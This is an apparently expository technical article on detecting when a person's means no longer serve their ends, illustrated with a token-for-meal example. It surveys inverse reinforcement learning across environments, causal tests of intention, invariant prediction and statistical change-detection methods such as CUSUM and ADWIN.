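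If a person can neither break nor repair the exchange, whether it works is exogenous, and their choices at the counter cannot show whether they also like living in a town with a working exchange, apart from the meals it brings. This ambiguity matters once someone gains control over whether the exchange works. A system that could repair it would need to know whether the person likes this to judge how much the repair was worth.

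### When the assumptions fail

The two-environment calculation assumes that the person's ends stay the same, that the learner knows the dynamics, and that the person has adapted to the change.

Suppose first that the person's ends change after the exchange fails. They start collecting tokens, and a token becomes worth 8.5 to them in itself. Adding the 0.10 chance of a meal worth 10 brings the token's total value back to 9.5, so its share stays at 96%. The learner wrongly concludes that the token was always an end and that the meal is worthless. Because it has two equations and two unknowns, it can fit the data exactly, and the fit doesn't reveal the error.

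Extra observations can test the assumptions. If the exchange later works half the time, a person who wants only the meal should take the token 73% of the time, and a clearly different share would show that at least one assumption is false. The learner also gets a warning if behaviour changes while the exchange still works 95% of the time. The two equations then have the same left-hand side but different right-hand sides, so no fixed reward fits both. The person's end could have changed, or they could have a false belief about the exchange.

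Errors about the dynamics also distort the estimates. If the learner's model gives the exchange a 0.50 chance of still working, when the person correctly puts the chance at 0.10, the learner will estimate the meal's worth at 18.9 and the token's at −8.4.

An outdated belief is the most misleading case for detecting a broken link, because it makes a means look like an end. The table shows what the learner infers if it uses the true chance of 0.10 while the person believes the chance is different. In every row, the true value of the token is 0 and that of the meal is 10.

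| Person's estimate of the chance after the change | Share choosing token | Inferred worth of token | Inferred worth of meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (fully adapted) | 27% | 0 | 10 |
| 0.50 (partly adapted) | 73% | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 (has not noticed) | 96% | 9.5 | 0 |

The learner can avoid this error by using the person's own estimate in the second equation. This gives the right answer for the partly adapted person. For the person who hasn't noticed, it makes the two equations identical. The learner then cannot tell a means from an end, as if it had only one environment, but this is still better than being confident in a wrong answer.

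Rolland and colleagues suggest that one person in a changing world could replace two experts in different environments, provided that the person adapts to the changes. A learner that watches only choices may not know whether the person has adapted. Rawat and Rust explain that structural econometricians try to infer both beliefs and preferences from behaviour. But a steady 96% is not enough to identify both, so the learner needs other evidence about the person's beliefs, such as their answer when asked how often the exchange works.

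### People who are still learning

People can reveal more about their preferences while they are still learning what their actions do than after they have learned it. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* illustrates this with a simulated person who chooses between two actions, one of which usually produces an apple and the other a banana. If both actions instead produce each fruit half the time, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so an observer can't tell from their choices which fruit they like. Someone who doesn't know this will tend to repeat an action that has just produced the fruit they like and to switch after getting the other one.

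Another experiment used four reward functions that lead to exactly the same settled behaviour, the kind of ambiguity that Cao and colleagues describe. Watching 500 episodes of a simulated person's settled behaviour gave the observer no information about which of the four was correct. When the person was still learning and made relatively few random errors, the observer became almost certain of the correct one.

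The same signal exists in the token example. The person from earlier remembers 20 exchanges, 19 of them successful. After ten failures in a row, their estimate of the chance that an exchange will succeed falls to 0.63, and they take the token 84% of the time. A collector who saw the same failures would still take it 96% of the time. An observer who sees both the failures and the choices can therefore start to tell the person from a collector long before the person comes to prefer the snack.

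The observer has to allow for learning, however. In a grid world with 25 possible rewards, an observer who wrongly treated a learning person as settled gave the true reward barely more than 4% probability after 181 episodes, little better than a random guess. Misjudging the details of how the person learned usually did much less harm. In one typical case, the observer gave the true reward at least 20% probability over a wide range of wrong settings. In the same grid world, settled people revealed more than learning people when their choices contained little noise. All the people in these experiments were simulated, and real people may learn differently.

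### Choosing environments in order to learn

A learner that can choose the environment does not have to wait for a useful change. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024), the learner picks the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. For each candidate, it finds the policy with the smallest expected loss, given its current beliefs about the reward. It then picks the candidate where that loss is largest, because its uncertainty about the reward harms its performance most there.

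In one test, the expert had to reach any of three goals in a maze while avoiding lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found out about the other two. When the learner moved the obstacles between demonstrations, it found all three goals after three mazes. Results on simulated control tasks were mixed. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, rewards from chosen environments scored 71 in new continuous mazes and rewards from randomly selected ones scored 53. On a swimming task, the scores were 69 and 53, but copying the expert beat both. Random selection did slightly better on the other two tasks.

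*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) added mathematical guarantees. Its learner first goes through the available environments in turn to estimate the reward roughly. It then collects demonstrations wherever they would reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain. The worst-case loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, and after the first phase the rate does not depend on how many environments there are. An environment outside that set can add a loss that no number of demonstrations removes, because part of the reward may matter only there.

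The method was tested on sets of 100 small mazes. A version that skipped the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to match the performance of a learner that took the mazes in turn and used 100. All the experiments used small problems and an expert who followed the noisy choice rule. The guarantees also cover experts who depart from this rule, but with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best policy.

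The learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. A noisy expert in such a maze wanders evenly over the open squares, which shows that none of those squares is worth more than another. In the earlier study, Kleine Buening and colleagues had regarded unsolvable mazes as a waste of demonstrations. The equivalent in the token example is to stop the exchange completely and make sure that the person knows. The choice between the token and the snack then depends only on what each is worth in itself. A person who wants tokens only for meals would take one 18% of the time, compared with 96% for a person who values the token itself at 9.5.

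## Causal tests of whether a means still leads to its end

A learner that stops the exchange and watches what the person does next changes one part of the world and leaves the rest alone. Structural causal models describe such changes. In these models, an equation called a mechanism sets each variable's value from its direct causes and random noise. A graph of the model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms and keeps the others.

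For the token example, the main part of the graph is a chain:

choice → token → exchange → meal → satisfaction

As before, the exchange succeeds 95% of the time and the meal adds 10 to the person's satisfaction. The choice also adds 3 to satisfaction by a second route, through the snack.

If the link breaks, the value on the arrow from token to exchange falls from 0.95 to 0.10. If the end changes, the value on the arrow from meal to satisfaction falls from 10 to 1.05. A belief is outdated when the real graph has changed but the person still chooses by the old one.

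### If you had the meal anyway, would you still want the token?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use such graphs to define what an agent intends. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would have made that action just as good. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would not light the fire if the money were coming anyway. The damage to the car was a side effect, because he would still light the fire if the car would be destroyed anyway.

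In the token example, taking the token is worth 9.5 and taking the snack is worth 3. If someone who took the snack also got the meal whenever the exchange would have worked, the snack would be worth 3 + 9.5 = 12.5. This is more than 9.5, so the person intended to get the meal.

But the person also intended to get the token. If a free token came with every snack, the person would have no reason to choose the token instead. Ward and colleagues want this result, because they count every necessary step towards a goal as intended. Their definition therefore distinguishes side effects from means and ends, but not means from ends.

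A learner can do that by guaranteeing the meal and checking whether the person still wants the token. The simplest way is to ask, "If you had the meal anyway, would you still want the token?" Psychologists use a similar procedure with animals, called contingency degradation, in which they give the animal food whether or not it acts. The table shows how people with different reasons for wanting the token would choose, with the same noise parameter of 2 as before.

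| Why the person wants the token | Share choosing token over snack now | Share if the meal comes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Only for a meal worth 10 | 96% | 18% |
| Partly for a meal worth 5, partly for itself (4.75) | 96% | 71% |
| Only for itself (9.5) | 96% | 96% |
| Only for a bus ride worth 9.5, which it also buys | 96% | 96% |

If the answer is no, the person wants the token for the meal. The meal may itself be a means to something else, such as health, and the learner can test this by repeating the question for the meal and health. If the answer is yes, the person either values the token itself or wants it for something other than the meal, so the learner should ask about the bus ride next. The question also has to rule out a second meal, since a hungry person might want the token for that.

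Neither answer shows whether the exchange still works. A learner that hasn't noticed the failure will say no, just as it would have before. The answer is still useful because it identifies what the learner has to monitor. If the learner asks while the exchange works and then monitors it, the learner will already know that the token has lost its purpose when the exchange fails.

People often have more than one reason for a choice, so testing one reason at a time is misleading. Suppose the exchange always works and brings a main dish worth 6 and a dessert worth 6, while the snack is worth 3. If only the main dish is guaranteed, choosing the snack gives a total of 9, but taking the token is still better at 12. The same is true if only the dessert is guaranteed. A learner that tested each dish separately would conclude that the person wanted neither. Ward and colleagues handle this by guaranteeing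 sets of outcomes and looking for the smallest set that makes the other action as good. They also limit intention to the circumstances in which the action makes a difference. For example, on a day when the canteen feeds everyone for free, a person's meal doesn't depend on taking a token.

### What the graph rules out

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the graph has a path of arrows from the agent's decision, through that outcome, to something it values. Conversely, they prove that for any graph with such a path, the agent intends the outcome under some set of mechanisms and probabilities.

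If the exchange closes for good, the arrow from token to exchange disappears, and so does the path to the meal. Someone who keeps taking tokens then has a reason other than meals, does not know about the closure, or is choosing carelessly. But if the exchange still works 10% of the time, the path remains, and the graph is the same as when it worked 95% of the time. The criterion can therefore detect that a link has vanished, but not that it has become very weak.

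### Tests on learning agents and language models

An AI system's answers about what it wants may be unreliable, and its beliefs are hard to inspect. Ward and colleagues therefore add a version of the definition that uses only behaviour. An observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. The two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change.

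They apply the behavioural version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In the default version, the coin is always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on that version, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not by itself its reason for running there. Agents trained with coins in many places changed course, so they did intend to get the coin.

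Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was meant to get the user to seek help. In another test, the researchers told the model to make the user say "banana", and that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". The model steered the user towards "monkey" first, then dropped that means and moved on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey". These are individual conversations, so they do not show how often the model behaves this way.

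The test went wrong in one case, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the result implies that the model had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence changed more than the one outcome it was meant to fix. The same could happen with people, since someone told that they will get the meal anyway may suspect that something is wrong with the tokens.

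### Keeping the relations that do not vary

A learner that lacks the control needed to guarantee an outcome can still look for relations that stay the same through changes it didn't cause. Such relations are called causally invariant. Economists use a related property, super exogeneity, to judge whether a relation will still hold after a policy changes.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a procedure. It needs a target variable, some possible causes, and data from at least two environments. For each set of possible causes, including the empty set, the procedure predicts the target from that set and tests whether the same prediction rule, with the same spread of errors, fits every environment. It discards the sets that fail and reports only the variables common to all the remaining sets.

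Suppose a person gets a token on half of all days and nothing on the others, and rates their satisfaction every evening. The learner has records from one period when exchanging the token worked 95% of the time and another when it worked 10% of the time.

| Predictors of satisfaction | Estimate when exchange works 95% of the time | Estimate when it works 10% of the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
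| None | Average of 4.75 | Average of 0.5 | Varies |
| Token | 9.5 per token | 1 per token | Varies |
| Meal | 10 per meal | 10 per meal | Stable |
| Token and meal | 0 per token, 10 per meal | 0 per token, 10 per meal | Stable |

Only the meal is in both stable sets, so the procedure returns the meal. Unlike the meal's worth, the token's apparent worth depends on the dynamics.

If the exchange keeps working but the end changes, with the meal's worth falling from 10 to 1.05, the estimates change in every row and no set is stable. A learner can therefore infer that the link is broken when the token's estimate is unstable and the meal's is stable, and that the end may have changed when no row is stable. The person has to give the ratings after the outcome, because a rating given when they receive the token reflects their belief about the exchange, which may be outdated.

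The procedure reports no causes when the data come from only one environment, because the empty set passes the test and shares no variables with any other set. If some set of true causes has the same relation to the target in every environment, the chance of reporting a variable outside that set is at most the chosen error rate, usually 5%. In simulations of 100 scenarios, Peters and colleagues found that their procedure stayed within that limit, while every competing method reached error rates of 40% or more in some scenarios. However, their procedure often misses true causes. It was the best method for recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of the scenarios, while a competing method, LiNGAM, was best in 54.

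A learner can create environments by splitting its records, for example by date. But it must not split them by satisfaction or by anything that satisfaction affects, since that can create differences that don't exist in the world.

### When nobody has listed the causes

Peters and colleagues assume that someone has already named the variables, but a system that learns from images or text has only pixels or words. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method for such systems. Its example is an image classifier trained on cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, which fails on a cow on a beach because it has learned to recognise the landscape. If cows appear on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from another, the difference is a clue that grass is not what makes something a cow. Developers usually hide this difference by shuffling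 all their data together.

The method trains a predictor Φ to make the following sum small:

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Rᵉ is the average error in environment e. The gradient measures how quickly that error would change if all the predictions were multiplied by a number w slightly different from 1. If the gradient is zero in every environment, rescaling the predictions would not reduce the error in any of them. λ sets how much this matters compared with accuracy. A predictor that assigns 9.5 to every token has a zero gradient while the exchange works and a large one after it fails, because much smaller predictions would then fit better. A predictor that assigns 10 to every meal has a zero gradient in both periods.

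A model trained in the ordinary way can depend almost entirely on the wrong variable. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which a regression predicts a target from its cause and its effect. A standard regression gives the cause and the effect weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in one environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in another. Only a regression that uses the cause alone gives the same weight, 1, in both. In the token example, the effect could be a tip that the satisfied person leaves. Tips predict satisfaction well, but a system that tried to satisfy people by arranging tips would fail.

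The main test in "Invariant Risk Minimization" was to tell low handwritten digits from high ones when the digits were coloured red or green and a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. Colour matched the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment. The new method scored 70.8% on the training environments and 66.9% on the test environment, close to the 73.0% that a model trained on grey images scored there.

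### Invariant rewards from several demonstrators

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) adds the same penalty to inverse reinforcement learning. The demonstrators all perform the same task but have different habits, and a reward learned from their pooled demonstrations can favour the most common habits. The method instead treats each demonstrator as an environment and penalises a reward that would need adjusting to fit any one of them.

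In a small grid world, three groups of demonstrators took different paths to the same corner, and one group supplied most of the data. The reward learned without the penalty followed the recorded paths and was only partly useful as a guide to the goal, while the reward learned with the penalty took the different routes into account.

The larger test used five simulated robots. For each robot, the team learned a reward from ten demonstrations, altered the robot's physics, and trained a new controller from scratch on the learned reward. The next table gives the true scores for one of three base algorithms after a change in body mass. The smoothness penalty is a standard, non-causal way to prevent overfitting.

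| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

In tests on five robots with three algorithms, the invariance penalty did better than using no penalty in all 15 comparisons and better than the smoothness penalty in 14. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, though, smoothness alone accounts for nearly all the gain. Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the penalty's strength separately for each robot, and they say the method's main limitation is that it has no automatic way to set this strength.

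The method depends on the assumption that differences among demonstrators act like interventions. Ovinnikov and colleagues list three ways this could happen: the demonstrators face different dynamics, start from different states, or have different preferences on top of a shared goal. They adopt the third. In the robot tests, however, the variety came from random noise added to 30% of a trained controller's actions, so those results provide little evidence about real differences in preference.

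Differences among demonstrators help the learner detect a means only if the exchange works for some of them and not for others, for the same reason that one environment was not enough earlier. If the exchange works for all of them, the token will look invariant however much their other habits vary, and the learner will keep it as part of the reward.

### Finding the mechanism that changed

A learner that already has a causal graph can compare old and new data and ask which mechanism is different. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, start from the fact that the probability of everything in the graph is a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. They measure change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are the same and grows as new data become less likely under the old one. The divergence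 of the whole is the sum of the divergences of the mechanisms:

D(new ‖ old) = Σ D(new mechanism ‖ old mechanism)

The table applies this formula to a person who chooses between the token and the snack.

| Event | Choice | Exchange, given a token | Satisfaction, given what the person ate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken link, which the person has noticed | 1.83 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Outdated belief | 0 | 2.29 | 0 |
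| Changed end | 1.83 | 0 | Above 0 |

Choices alone could not separate a broken link the person has noticed from a changed end, because the choice column is the same for both. The other two columns separate them, but the learner needs records of exchanges and of satisfaction to fill them in. The exchange contributes more when the belief is outdated, because the person still uses the exchange often.

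Adding the person's belief to the graph as a cause of their choice makes the result even clearer. When the person notices that the link is broken, their belief changes, but they choose as anyone with that belief and those tastes would, so the choice mechanism contributes 0. When the person's end changes, the mechanism contributes 1.83, as before.

Explaining a change in a single number, such as average satisfaction, is harder. Budhathoki and colleagues replace the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time and record how much the number changes at each step. Because each change depends on the order of replacement, they average each mechanism's effect over all possible orders. This average is the mechanism's Shapley value, a concept from game theory. In the token example, average satisfaction falls from 9.3 to 2.5 after the person notices the broken link. The method attributes 5.2 of the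 fall to the exchange and 1.6 to the person's choices.

That second figure is misleading, since switching to the snack made the person better off. With the exchange broken, they would have averaged only 1.1 had they kept choosing as before. The switch is blamed because, in the order where the choices change first, the person avoids tokens that still work. Budhathoki and colleagues assume that each mechanism can change without affecting the others, but a person who adapts to the exchange violates this assumption. A learner should therefore use the method to identify which mechanisms changed, and be careful about using it to divide up the harm.

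Later work uses the same approach. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) improves the estimates but still requires the same causal graph before and after the change. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) applies the approach to monitoring machine learning systems. Its rule of thumb is that a variable's mechanism has changed if the variable shifts while its direct causes stay stable. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) uses the approach to rank the mechanisms that differ between two states of a system.

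### Objections and replies

Many situations offer too few environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies data in which some features keep a fixed relation to the label and others do not. In the linear case, invariant risk minimization finds the right predictor if there are more environments than unreliable features. Otherwise, it relies on the unreliable ones. A reward model for a chat assistant might depend on thousands of such features, and few developers could collect that many distinct environments. Arjovsky and colleagues report that two environments were often enough in their experiments, although they could not prove a general result for non-linear problems. The token example needs only two because it has few variables.

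More environments don't always help. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the coloured digits to two binary signals, one reliable and one not. When they reversed the unreliable signal, the invariant predictor had an error of 0.18 and ordinary training 0.28, but the practical version of invariant risk minimisation had 0.38. They proved that this kind of failure can persist even with infinitely many environments, because the practical version checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help and so accepts some predictors that are not invariant. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that, in the non-linear case, a predictor can look almost perfectly invariant in training and still fail when conditions become very different, as they may when a means stops leading to its end.

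*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) describes one proposed repair and reports a test error of 0.29 on one version of the coloured digits, compared with 0.47 for the best original variant, 0.73 for ordinary training and 0.24 for a predictor given the right answer. This is encouraging, but the problem is small and artificial. When someone can name the possible means and ends, the older procedure of Peters and colleagues is safer because it tests each set of variables directly and doesn't have to discover them.

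Unmeasured causes can undermine even that procedure. Suppose the exchange fails because the canteen has changed hands, and the new cook is worse. The worth of a meal then falls along with the chance of getting one, no set of predictors is stable, and the learner sees the pattern that a changed end would produce, even though the person's tastes haven't changed. Recording the quality of the food would solve this. Peters and colleagues also extend their guarantee to some hidden causes, but only those that behave the same way in every environment, and the new cook doesn't meet that condition. The procedure would at least report nothing here rather than name a false cause.

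Ends also vary among people, and methods that look for agreement can treat this variation as noise. If half the demonstrators love the meal and half are indifferent to it, its value varies across them, and a penalty on variation would push the learner to discard a real end of half the group. Comparing each person with themselves over time avoids the problem if their ends stay mostly fixed. Peters and colleagues allow for occasional exceptions by letting the target's mechanism change in a limited number of environments. To allow for one such change, the learner needs at least three environments, so that two remain to compare.

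## Statistical tests for a relation that has changed

To compare old data with new, a learner has to know where the old data end. A learner that watches exchanges one at a time doesn't know this, so after each failure it has to decide whether the failure was due to chance or the relation has changed. Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. Machine learning researchers study it as concept drift, a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the quantity it predicts. Economists also have tests that date breaks in data, but those tests use a complete record, and a learner needs to detect a change soon after it happens.

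### Changed inputs and changed relations

Let x be a model's inputs and y the outcome. The data depend on p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y|x), the probability of each outcome given the input. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) calls a change in p(y|x) real drift and a change in p(x) alone virtual drift.

Suppose a model uses what a person takes to predict whether they will get a meal. If better alternatives become available and the person takes fewer tokens, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but each token still brings a meal 95% of the time. This is virtual drift. If the exchange of tokens for meals fails, the same input leads to a different outcome, which is real drift.

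No method can detect a pure change in the relation from input data alone. Suppose the exchange fails but people go on taking tokens as often as before. The inputs then have the same probability distribution as when the exchange worked, so a detector that uses only inputs will raise alarms equally often in both cases. It can react only after the failure has changed the inputs, for example because people have noticed the failure and now take fewer tokens.

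Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, inserted artificial changes into seven real data streams. One change reordered the input features. Another, called a label swap, gave one class of examples a new label without changing the inputs, much as a means can stop serving its end without looking any different. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes found, and is 1 for a perfect detector. A detector called ABCD(X), which monitors only inputs, scored 0.98 on abrupt reorderings and 0.0 on abrupt label swaps.

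Whether an event counts as real drift also depends on which relation the model describes. For a model that predicts choices from the menu, real drift occurs when the person's ends change or when the person learns that the exchange has failed. For a model that predicts whether a token brings a meal, real drift occurs only when the exchange fails, even if the person has not yet learned of it.

### Four ways to detect a change

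E. S. Page published the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe the standard version. The learner first specifies how probable each observation is before the change, f₀, and after it, f₁. Each new observation x then adds to a running total W, which never falls below zero:

W ← max(0, W + ln[f₁(x) / f₀(x)])

The learner raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. In the token example, a successful exchange adds ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25 to W and a failed one adds ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89. If b is ln 1000, or about 6.91, two failures in a row raise W from 0 to 5.78, and a third raises it to 8.67 and sets off the alarm. Without the floor at zero, a long run of successes would make W very negative, and later failures would have to cancel that before W could approach the threshold.

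CUSUM requires a guess at the new success rate. The Drift Detection Method, which dates from 2004, needs only a model's errors. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, let the model predict each outcome before seeing it. After i predictions, they calculate the error rate p and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i), and keep the values p_min and s_min from the point where p + s was lowest. The method then applies three rules:

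1. If p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start saving examples.
2. If p + s goes on to reach p_min + 3s_min, declare a change and train a new model on only the examples since the warning.
3. If the error rate falls back first, treat the warning as a false alarm.

A learner that always expects the exchange to work is wrong 5% of the time before the change. If the exchange stops working after 100 typical observations, the method detects the change at about the fifth failure. After 1,000 typical observations, it needs about 16 failures, because the error rate is averaged over the whole history and old successes dilute the new failures. In tests by Gama and colleagues, the benefit depended on both the data and the model. On one artificial dataset with abrupt changes, the method cut a neural network's final error rate from 0.351 to 0.002. On a dataset with gradual changes, it cut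 the neural network's error rate only from 0.233 to 0.225, but a decision tree's from 0.205 to 0.109.

Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007, avoids this dilution by discarding old data. It keeps a window of recent observations and considers different ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than ε, it drops the older part:

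ε = √[ln(4n/δ) / 2m], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ controls how often the method cuts the window by mistake. With 100 typical exchanges in the window and δ = 0.002, the method detects the change after about 10 exchanges at the new success rate. It is slower than CUSUM in this case because it assumes nothing about the success rate before or after the change. For the same reason, it can detect that a broken exchange has started working again.

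Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate a probability for every possible run length, meaning the number of observations since the last change. The learner has to specify a hazard H, the chance of a change at each step. It then repeats these steps for each observation:

1. For each run length, predict the observation from the data in that run alone.
2. Multiply the probability of each run length by the probability it gave to what actually happened.
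3. Pass a share 1 − H of the result to a run that is one step longer, and the remaining share H to a new run of length zero.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and add the observation to each continuing run's data.

Suppose the learner has seen 95 successes in 100 exchanges, expects a change about once in 1,000 exchanges, and regards every success rate as equally likely after a change. The probability of a recent change is about 12% after two failures in a row, 54% after three, and 91% after four. The learner can use these probabilities without setting an alarm threshold. Its estimate of the token's value is about 5.6 after three failures and 2.7 after four, so it switches to the snack, which is worth 3, after the fourth failure.

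The number of run lengths to track grows with every observation, but Adams and MacKay suggest dropping those with negligible probability. In one of their tests, on magnetic measurements taken while drilling a well, the estimated run length dropped to zero at points that closely matched abrupt changes in the data.

### False alarms and detection delay

A lower threshold produces faster alarms, but more of them are false. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with an average that changes by too little to see on a plot. CUSUM detected the change after 60 observations with a threshold of 2, but with a threshold of 1 it raised a false alarm long before the change occurred.

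If the learner can tolerate one false alarm in γ observations on average, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln γ / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old, which was also used to measure how much each mechanism in the causal graph had changed. After the change, each observation adds D to the CUSUM total on average. Xie and colleagues report that no method can detect the change faster than this when false alarms are very rare, and that CUSUM achieves this speed with a threshold of ln γ.

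For γ = 1,000, the threshold is ln 1000, or about 6.91. If the exchange's success rate falls from 0.95 to 0.10, each exchange adds 2.38 to the total on average, and the delay is 6.91/2.38, or about 3 exchanges. If it falls only to 0.80, each exchange adds 0.14 on average and the delay is about 49 exchanges. The formula is approximate, and an exact calculation for the larger fall gives an average delay of 3.6 exchanges, because the total rises in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold. The exact calculation also gives nearly 7,000 exchanges between false alarms.

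CUSUM can make false alarms much rarer with little added delay. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. Raising γ from a thousand to a million doubles the delay from about 3 exchanges to about 6. These figures already allow for bad timing, such as a change just after a success has returned the total to zero. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes a standard measure that takes the worst case over both the time of the change and the data before it.

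The 49-exchange delay may do no harm, because a token with a success rate of 0.80 is worth 8, still much more than the snack. But if the snack were worth 8.5, the person would lose 0.5 on each exchange after the smaller fall, or about 25 before the alarm. After the larger fall, with a snack worth 3, the person loses 2 on each exchange, or about 6 in total. A small fall can therefore do more harm than a large one if it takes much longer to detect.

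The calculation assumes that exchanges succeed or fail independently. If the exchange machine sometimes jams for an hour, three failures in a row will be common even though the link has not changed. The learner then needs either a model that includes jams or a higher threshold.

### Monitoring the link, the end or the choices

The learner could apply the same test to the exchange, to the arrival of the meal, or to the person's choices. The table compares these three options using the delay formula with γ = 1,000 and a detector tuned to each change. Delays are counted in choices between the token and the snack. A meal can come only from a token.

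| What the learner monitors | Broken link, before the person notices | Broken link, after the person has adapted | Changed end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each exchange succeeds | 3 | 11 | No signal |
| Whether a meal arrives | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Which option the person chooses | No signal | 4 | 4 |

Monitoring a person's choices detects the change in about 4 choices once the person has adapted, but gives no signal before then. The person who remembered 20 old exchanges needed about 65 new ones just to become indifferent. During that time, a learner that monitors the exchange itself has evidence of the change and a reason to warn the person.

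The exchange is the best thing to monitor for a broken link because it gives no signal when only the person's end has changed. The detection delay rises to 11 choices after the person adapts, because they then take the token only 27% of the time, which leaves fewer exchanges to observe.

Monitoring the meal catches breaks in parts of the chain that the learner isn't watching. If the exchange accepts the token but the kitchen has run out of food, only the missing meal reveals the problem. But a person who no longer wants meals will also get fewer of them, so this alarm doesn't identify the cause. Other routes to the same end can hide a failure. If the person gets a meal some other way half of the times a token fails, the delay in the first column rises from about 4 choices to about 11.

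A learner with enough resources should therefore monitor all three separately, because the combination of alarms is better evidence of the cause than any single alarm.

Pooling data from different means saves effort but makes a change much slower to detect. Suppose a person uses ten means equally often, each with a success rate of 0.95, and one falls to 0.10. The overall success rate falls to 0.865, and a test on the pooled data needs about 130 uses to detect the change, 13 of them involving the broken means. A separate test for each means detects it after about 3 uses of the broken one. Running ten tests produces ten times as many false alarms, but raising each threshold to ln 10,000 corrects for this and lengthens the delay only to about 4 uses.

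### When the end arrives late or nobody measures it

Exchanging a token shows at once whether it still works, but many means take months or years to produce their ends. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites research in which developers took from one day to more than 11 years to discover software defects, with medians usually at or below 90 days. A common compromise is to count a software change as sound if no defect appears within 90 days. A learner that does this gets its data sooner, but it records every failure that appears after the cutoff as a success.

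*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes harmless delays from misleading ones. If neither the delay nor the selection of outcomes depends on the outcome or on the model, the learner's estimate is only out of date. For example, if every result of an exchange came 50 exchanges late, the alarm would come after about 53 exchanges instead of 3.

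The estimate is biased if successes and failures arrive at different speeds. Suppose a successful exchange brings the meal the same day, but the person waits a month before concluding that an exchange has failed. Just after the link breaks, the only new exchanges with known results will be successes. If a learner counts only recent exchanges with known results, its estimated success rate could rise from 95% to 100%. It should also track the share of exchanges that remain unresolved after a day, which would jump from 5% to 90%.

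Researchers have tried to detect changes when no outcomes are available. *STUDD* (2021) trains a second model to imitate the one in use and checks for a rise in imitation errors. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, adapt industrial control charts to this setting and report that their method detects more changes than earlier ones when computing power is limited. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) aims to raise an alarm only when a change increases the model's errors, while limiting false alarms. These methods can be useful when a change in the inputs accompanies the harm, but the earlier argument still applies to all of them, because a token looks the same whether or not the exchange works.

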